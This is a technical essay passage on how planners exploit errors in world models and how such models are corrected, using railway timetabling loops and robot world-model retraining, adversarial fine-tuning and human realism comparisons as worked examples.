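This argument assumes the first action has exactly the predicted effect. If the floor is slippery and the cart moves 4.5 metres instead of 4, it has 5.5 metres left and needs 6. Engineers can allow for such errors by planning with a margin, for example by treating the edge as closer than it is. They then need to know how large the error can get. As with uncertainty penalties, this limit must hold for the actions the search is most likely to choose, not just for most actions.

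Recursive feasibility and recoverable robustness both require planners to establish, before acting, that a repair will be possible. Recoverable robustness also limits how far the repaired timetable may depart from the published one, because the published timetable is a commitment to passengers. Recursive feasibility only ensures that the planner can keep obeying its constraints, which the cart could do by standing still forever.

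On a railway, obeying the constraints is often easier than getting trains to their destinations, because a train can usually stop at a signal and wait. In the Flatland simulator, two deadlocked trains obey every rule by standing still, so the next planning problem always has a solution, but neither train arrives.

### Errors that replanning repeats

Replanning corrects some model errors even if the model never changes. Suppose a robot arm has to move 8 centimetres, and its real movement is always $g$ times what the model predicts. The planner carries out a share $h$ of each plan before it searches again. If $e_n$ is the remaining distance after $n$ plans, then

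$$e_{n+1}=(1-gh)\,e_n .$$

| Real movement compared with prediction ($g$) | Share of the plan carried out ($h$) | Remaining distance after each plan (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | all | 8, −4, 2, −1, … |
| 2 | all | 8, −8, 8, −8, … |
| 2 | one fifth | 8, 4.8, 2.9, 1.7, … |
| 0 | any | 8, 8, 8, 8, … |

If the arm moves 1.5 times as far as predicted, it overshoots the target but gets closer each time. If it moves twice as far as predicted and carries out every plan in full, it swings back and forth forever. Replanning after a fifth of each plan prevents this, because the arm can correct its course before it overshoots.

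Replanning doesn't help in the last row, where an obstacle missing from the model blocks the arm. The arm stays where it is, so the next search starts from the same position with the same wrong prediction. An agent whose model predicts a path through a wall can get stuck in the same way, though a random search may happen to find another route. Frequent replanning therefore works well when the model misjudges how far an action goes, but poorly when it predicts that an impossible action will succeed.

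### Actions that cannot be undone

Replanning can only help if the failure can still be repaired. A cart that has fallen off a platform can't get back up by replanning. In the simulated WebShop store, an attempt ends with the purchase, so an agent that buys the wrong item can't use what it learns from the mistake.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each plan succeeds with probability $q$, and a share $r$ of the failures are irreversible. After any other failure, the agent tries again. Its probability $P$ of eventually succeeding satisfies $P=q+(1-q)(1-r)P$, which gives

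$$P=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,r}.$$

| Success rate of a single plan | No failures irreversible | 10% irreversible | 50% irreversible | All irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The model assumes that attempts are independent and unlimited. This favours the planners, because one with a faulty world model may repeat the same mistake. Under these assumptions, all three planners eventually succeed if every failure is reversible. If half the failures are final, the weakest planner succeeds a third of the time and the best one almost always.

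A planner can therefore get good results with replanning even when its individual plans are bad. Tian and colleagues point out that most benchmarks report success only with replanning, which doesn't show how often a single search ends in an adversarial plan. On Wall, a failed attempt does no lasting harm. Someone who saw only the high success rate with replanning there might trust the planner with a task where the first attempt has to work. Reporting the first plan's success rate as well would prevent this.

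A planner could also avoid actions it can't undo. For example, it could reject any plan unless the model predicts a way back to a safe state after each step. But this test relies on the same model as the plan. If the model wrongly predicts that the cart can reverse up a steep ramp, the planner may send it down the ramp to reach a goal at the bottom.

The test is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the model's predictions. A robot could be limited to moves it has already reversed in the real world, but then it would never try a new route. People can also change the environment so that mistakes are easier to fix. If a shop accepts returns, a wrong purchase causes only a delay. Similarly, the reserve trainset at the northern end of the Dutch line allows a trip that would have been cancelled to run late instead.

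## Correcting the model after a planner has exploited it

Dispatchers and replanning agents repair a plan that has gone wrong but leave the model unchanged, so the next search can exploit the same error. A failed plan shows where the model is wrong and that the error affects which plan the planner chooses. Many model errors never affect that choice, so a planner's failures are a good guide to which errors to correct first.

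### Returning conflicts to the coarse timetable model

Railway researchers have automated this kind of correction. A macroscopic model is fast enough to search but permits timetables that the signals don't. Some earlier systems checked the finished timetable in a microscopic model but did not use the conflicts they found to improve it. Bešinović, Goverde and colleagues (2016), in *An integrated micro–macro approach to robust railway timetabling*, adjust running times and headways repeatedly until the timetable works in the detailed model too. Bešinović, whose doctoral thesis reprints the paper, describes these steps:

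1. The microscopic model computes minimum running times and headways and passes them to the macroscopic model.
2. The macroscopic model makes 1,000 attempts at a timetable, adding the train lines one at a time in random order. It keeps the attempt with the lowest cost, which depends on travel times, cancelled trains, connections and how long simulated delays last.
3. The microscopic model works out how each train has to drive to match this timetable, and from that the blocking times.
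4. If the blocking times of two trains overlap, the program raises the minimum headway between them by the length of the overlap.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no overlap remains.
6. The program then checks what share of the time trains occupy each line. If the share exceeds the norm of the International Union of Railways, the program lets fast trains run more slowly and slow trains run faster, because trains with similar speeds need less capacity. It then returns to step 2.

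Let $e_{il}$ be the time at which train $i$ releases block section $l$, and $b_{jl}$ the time from which the following train $j$ needs it. The overlap and the new headway are

$$c_{ij}=\max_l\,(e_{il}-b_{jl}),\qquad h_{ij}\leftarrow h_{ij}+c_{ij}\quad\text{if } c_{ij}>0.$$

In the earlier example with a 6 km block section, the macroscopic model required three minutes between trains, and the blocking times overlapped by one minute. Step 4 raises the headway to four minutes. Suppose the next timetable gives train 1 some slack, so it runs at 100 km/h instead of 120. It now takes 3.6 minutes to run through the section instead of 3.0, and the blocking times overlap again, by about 0.6 minutes. The headway rises to 4.6 minutes. Conflicts can therefore appear even though the first headways came from the detailed model, because those headways were calculated for speeds that the optimizer later changed.

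The test network connects Utrecht, Eindhoven, Tilburg and Nijmegen and carries 40 trains an hour. The detailed model has 950 block sections, while the coarse model has only 15 stations and junctions, with 2,027 minimum headways between trains. In *A three-level framework for performance-based railway timetabling*, Goverde, Bešinović and colleagues applied the same loop to nearly the same network with 41 trains an hour and produced a timetable without conflicts. Trains occupied the busiest line 57.8% of the time, just under the norm of 60%. Journeys between Utrecht and Eindhoven took 7% to 8% longer than the minimum.

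No trains ran to the timetable, so these results come only from the models. They show that the loop can make the coarse model's timetable meet the detailed model's constraints.

The loop doesn't need to make the coarse model accurate everywhere. Many of the 2,027 headways may stay too short without harm, because no trains in the final timetable run that close together.

### Collecting data where the planner goes

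A learned model has no list of headways to adjust. Its developers can instead record what happens when the planner acts and train the model on the recordings. Sommer and Schilling did this in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), using a neural network planner that learns how to improve a plan step by step. It needs nine rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method. Because the planner trains entirely inside a fixed world model, it can learn to exploit that model's errors.

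Some of its failures on Cube, the task with a robot arm, occurred because LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the gripper missed. A better search can't fix this, so Sommer and Schilling corrected the model. They ran the trained planner in the environment and fine-tuned the world model on the resulting episodes, including failures. They then retrained the planner in the corrected model. They call this a Dyna iteration, after a 1991 design by Richard Sutton that combines learning, planning and acting.

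| World model | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| PLDM | 14.7% | 6.7% |

An agent that does nothing fails on 44% of these problems, so both planners were already good. The repair removed about a third of the remaining failures with LeWorldModel and more than half with PLDM, another world model. LeWorldModel also predicted far fewer false grasps. The researchers ran two rounds with each model and used separate validation problems to choose which round to keep. They kept the second for PLDM but the first for LeWorldModel, so another round of data does not always help. They say that when exploitation returns is still an open question.

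A similar procedure did less well in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), where the planner follows the gradient of the predicted cost through DINO-WM. In Online World Modeling, the researchers ran the planner's plans in the simulator, added the true outcomes to the training data and fine-tuned the model. Success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, but stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall. On PointMaze, the gap between predicted and true costs during the search did not shrink. The researchers conclude that a lack of data about the states the planner visits is not necessarily the cause of the gap.

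The two results may differ because the models had different kinds of errors. A missed grasp is a distinct kind of event, so a few recordings of one can teach a model that the cube stays on the table when the gripper misses. If a model has small errors all around its training data, each new recording corrects one of them, and the planner's search can move to another error nearby.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

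Agrawal and colleagues had more success with a method that collects no new data. Adversarial World Modeling looks for small changes to recorded examples that make the model's prediction as bad as possible, then trains the model on the changed examples. If $z_t$ is a recorded state, $a_t$ the action and $z_{t+1}$ the next state, the model $f_\theta$ learns by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon_z,\ \|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

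The inner maximum finds the worst change within the limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce the resulting error. Computing the exact maximum would take too long, so the researchers start from a random small change, take one step in the direction that increases the error fastest, and cut off anything beyond the limits. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

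For example, suppose an action of 1.00 moves an agent one unit, and the model predicts this correctly. But for an action of 1.05, it predicts a move of 1.5 units. A planner that maximizes distance will choose 1.05. Adversarial fine-tuning finds this action and trains the model to predict a move of one unit there too. The correct distance is probably about 1.05 units, so the new target is slightly wrong but much closer than 1.5.

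The example also shows why the changes have to be small. With a limit of 0.5, the model would learn that an action of 1.5 moves the agent one unit, which is as bad as the original error. In the experiments, changing the states too much could lower success considerably.

The table shows success rates on 50 problems per task. The last column is for the cross-entropy method with the original model.

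| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After Online World Modeling | After adversarial fine-tuning | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

With 50 problems, a difference of 16 percentage points is only eight problems, but the improvement appears on all four tasks. Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between predicted and true costs. When the researchers plotted predicted cost for many variations of a plan on Push-T, they found fewer local minima after adversarial fine-tuning and almost no change after Online World Modeling.

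All the planners replanned up to ten times per problem, which can hide failed first plans. The cross-entropy method may also be less safe than it looks here. Agrawal and colleagues found practically no gap between its predicted and true costs on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues note the method's reputation for being comparatively robust to model error. They found no adversarial plans from it on PointMaze, but many on Wall.

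Adversarial fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to small changes, but it can't teach the model facts missing from the recordings, because the training target is always a recorded next state. A model fine-tuned on recordings with no missed grasps won't learn that grasps can miss, and one fine-tuned on recordings with wrong positions, as on Wall, won't learn the correct ones.

### Asking people which prediction is more realistic

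People can often see that a prediction is wrong without being able to demonstrate the right behaviour. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this ability to correct a world model without further contact with the environment. A person compares two short imagined sequences and chooses the more physically realistic one. If people were instead asked which sequence does better at the task, they might prefer one in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall, which would reinforce the error.

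Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the events in sequence $\sigma$. The method treats the model as predicting that a person will prefer $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ with probability

$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}.$$

Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the answers. Suppose an agent next to a wall tries to walk through it, and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to passing through and 0.2 to staying put. For single steps like this, the formula reduces to $0.2/(0.2+0.8)=0.2$, so the model predicts only a 20% chance that a person will call staying put more realistic. If the person does call it more realistic, training raises the probability of staying put.

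Each comparison provides little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to become roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* therefore focuses on correcting an existing model and selects comparisons mostly from states where three versions of that model disagree. It measures the disagreement again after each round of training to select the next comparisons.

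The researchers tested this on mazes, using models that had each learned from 500 recorded transitions. The table shows the share of transitions the model predicts correctly before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

| Maze | Before | Questions about random states | Questions chosen by *RENEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
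| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

A program that knew the true rules answered every question correctly. Human answers would be noisier. The mazes are also tiny. A single 10 × 10 maze with four possible moves per cell has at most 400 transitions, so 1,600 comparisons are enough for at least four per transition.

The study measured prediction errors but did not test whether a planner still exploited the corrected models. An accuracy of 97.2% could leave about 11 of 400 transitions wrong. If one of those errors opens a gap in a wall, a shortest-path planner will go through it whenever that shortens the route.

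Choosing questions by disagreement mostly misses errors that all versions of the model share, as on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. The timetable loop avoids this because it checks the plan the optimizer chose. *RENEW* could do the same by asking people about steps in the planner's best plans, but it currently draws the actions at random.

People can also judge only what is visible in the model's predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls. The model for Wall underestimated how far the agent moves, but its predictions still looked realistic, so people comparing them would probably not have noticed the error.

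### When the loop ends

The inner part of the timetable loop must end if the program never lowers a headway after raising it and measures overlaps in whole seconds. Each round that finds a conflict raises at least one of the 2,027 headways by at least a second, and no headway can usefully exceed an hour in a timetable that repeats every hour, so the number of rounds is finite. This argument doesn't cover step 6, which changes running times. The result may still be disappointing, because the macroscopic model can cancel trains that no longer fit. A headway raised because of a slow train also stays high if a later timetable makes the train faster, which wastes capacity.

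Retraining a learned model offers no such guarantee, because it changes predictions throughout the model, including correct ones. In *RENEW*'s experiments on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model's average error rose from 0.038 to 0.043 after 100,000 comparisons about randomly chosen states. It fell to 0.026 when the comparisons were chosen by disagreement.

How much this matters depends on how many new errors each repair creates. Suppose a model badly overrates 20 plans, the planner tries one of them at a time, and each failure leads to a repair that removes one error but creates $r$ new ones on average. The expected number of failures before none are left is then

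$$20+20r+20r^2+\dots=\frac{20}{1-r}\qquad\text{for } r<1.$$

The expected number of failures is 20 if repairs create no new errors, 40 if $r=0.5$ and 200 if $r=0.9$. It is infinite if $r$ is 1 or more. A repair can also remove many errors at once, as the recordings of missed grasps probably did, which makes the loop much shorter.

Developers don't need to remove every error from the model. They can stop once the planner's chosen plans work, even though an imperfect model almost always remains exploitable to some degree. This criterion is clear for a timetable, which is a single plan that stays in force for months. It is harder to apply to a robot, which makes a new plan for every start and goal. Success on one set of problems is evidence about similar problems, but a new goal may lead the search to an error that no earlier plan has used.

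The detailed rail model also shows definitively whether a timetable has conflicts. After each repair to a learned model, developers have to use new problems to estimate how often plans still fail.

### What a failure costs

In the timetable loop, a failure wastes only computing time. The macroscopic search is designed to take tens of seconds, and a conflict shows which two trains are too close and by how many seconds. Failures on the real railway, like Britain's in May 2018, are far more serious. They may reveal a constraint that the detailed model lacks, but no railway would introduce a doubtful timetable just to discover missing constraints.

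Robots can fail with little consequence in a suitable laboratory. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which robots learned tasks from camera images in a few hundred trials, or two to three hours including resets and training. In one system, a robot practised on objects in a bin whose sloping edges kept them from falling out, so it could collect data without anyone present. The planner in that system sometimes exploited errors in the learned model. More attempts there mainly take robot time, but collecting data outside the laboratory is much harder, according to the review.

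Sommer and Schilling tested retraining in simulation, as did Agrawal and colleagues. A failed grasp has almost no consequences there, so the experiments don't show how many failures retraining would require on a physical robot. Agrawal and colleagues consider the need for a simulator a major drawback of Online World Modeling. Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't need a simulator because it uses only existing recordings.

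Human comparisons avoid real failures but take time. At five seconds each, the 1,600 comparisons for a maze would take a little over two hours, and a million would take almost 1,400 hours. A robot that records one transition per second collects 1,000 in 17 minutes. Recording failures is usually better where they are harmless, but comparisons are more attractive when the missing data would come from accidents. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. Collecting more examples of that on the road would be irresponsible, but a person shown an imagined version could say at once that the pedestrian would not have disappeared.
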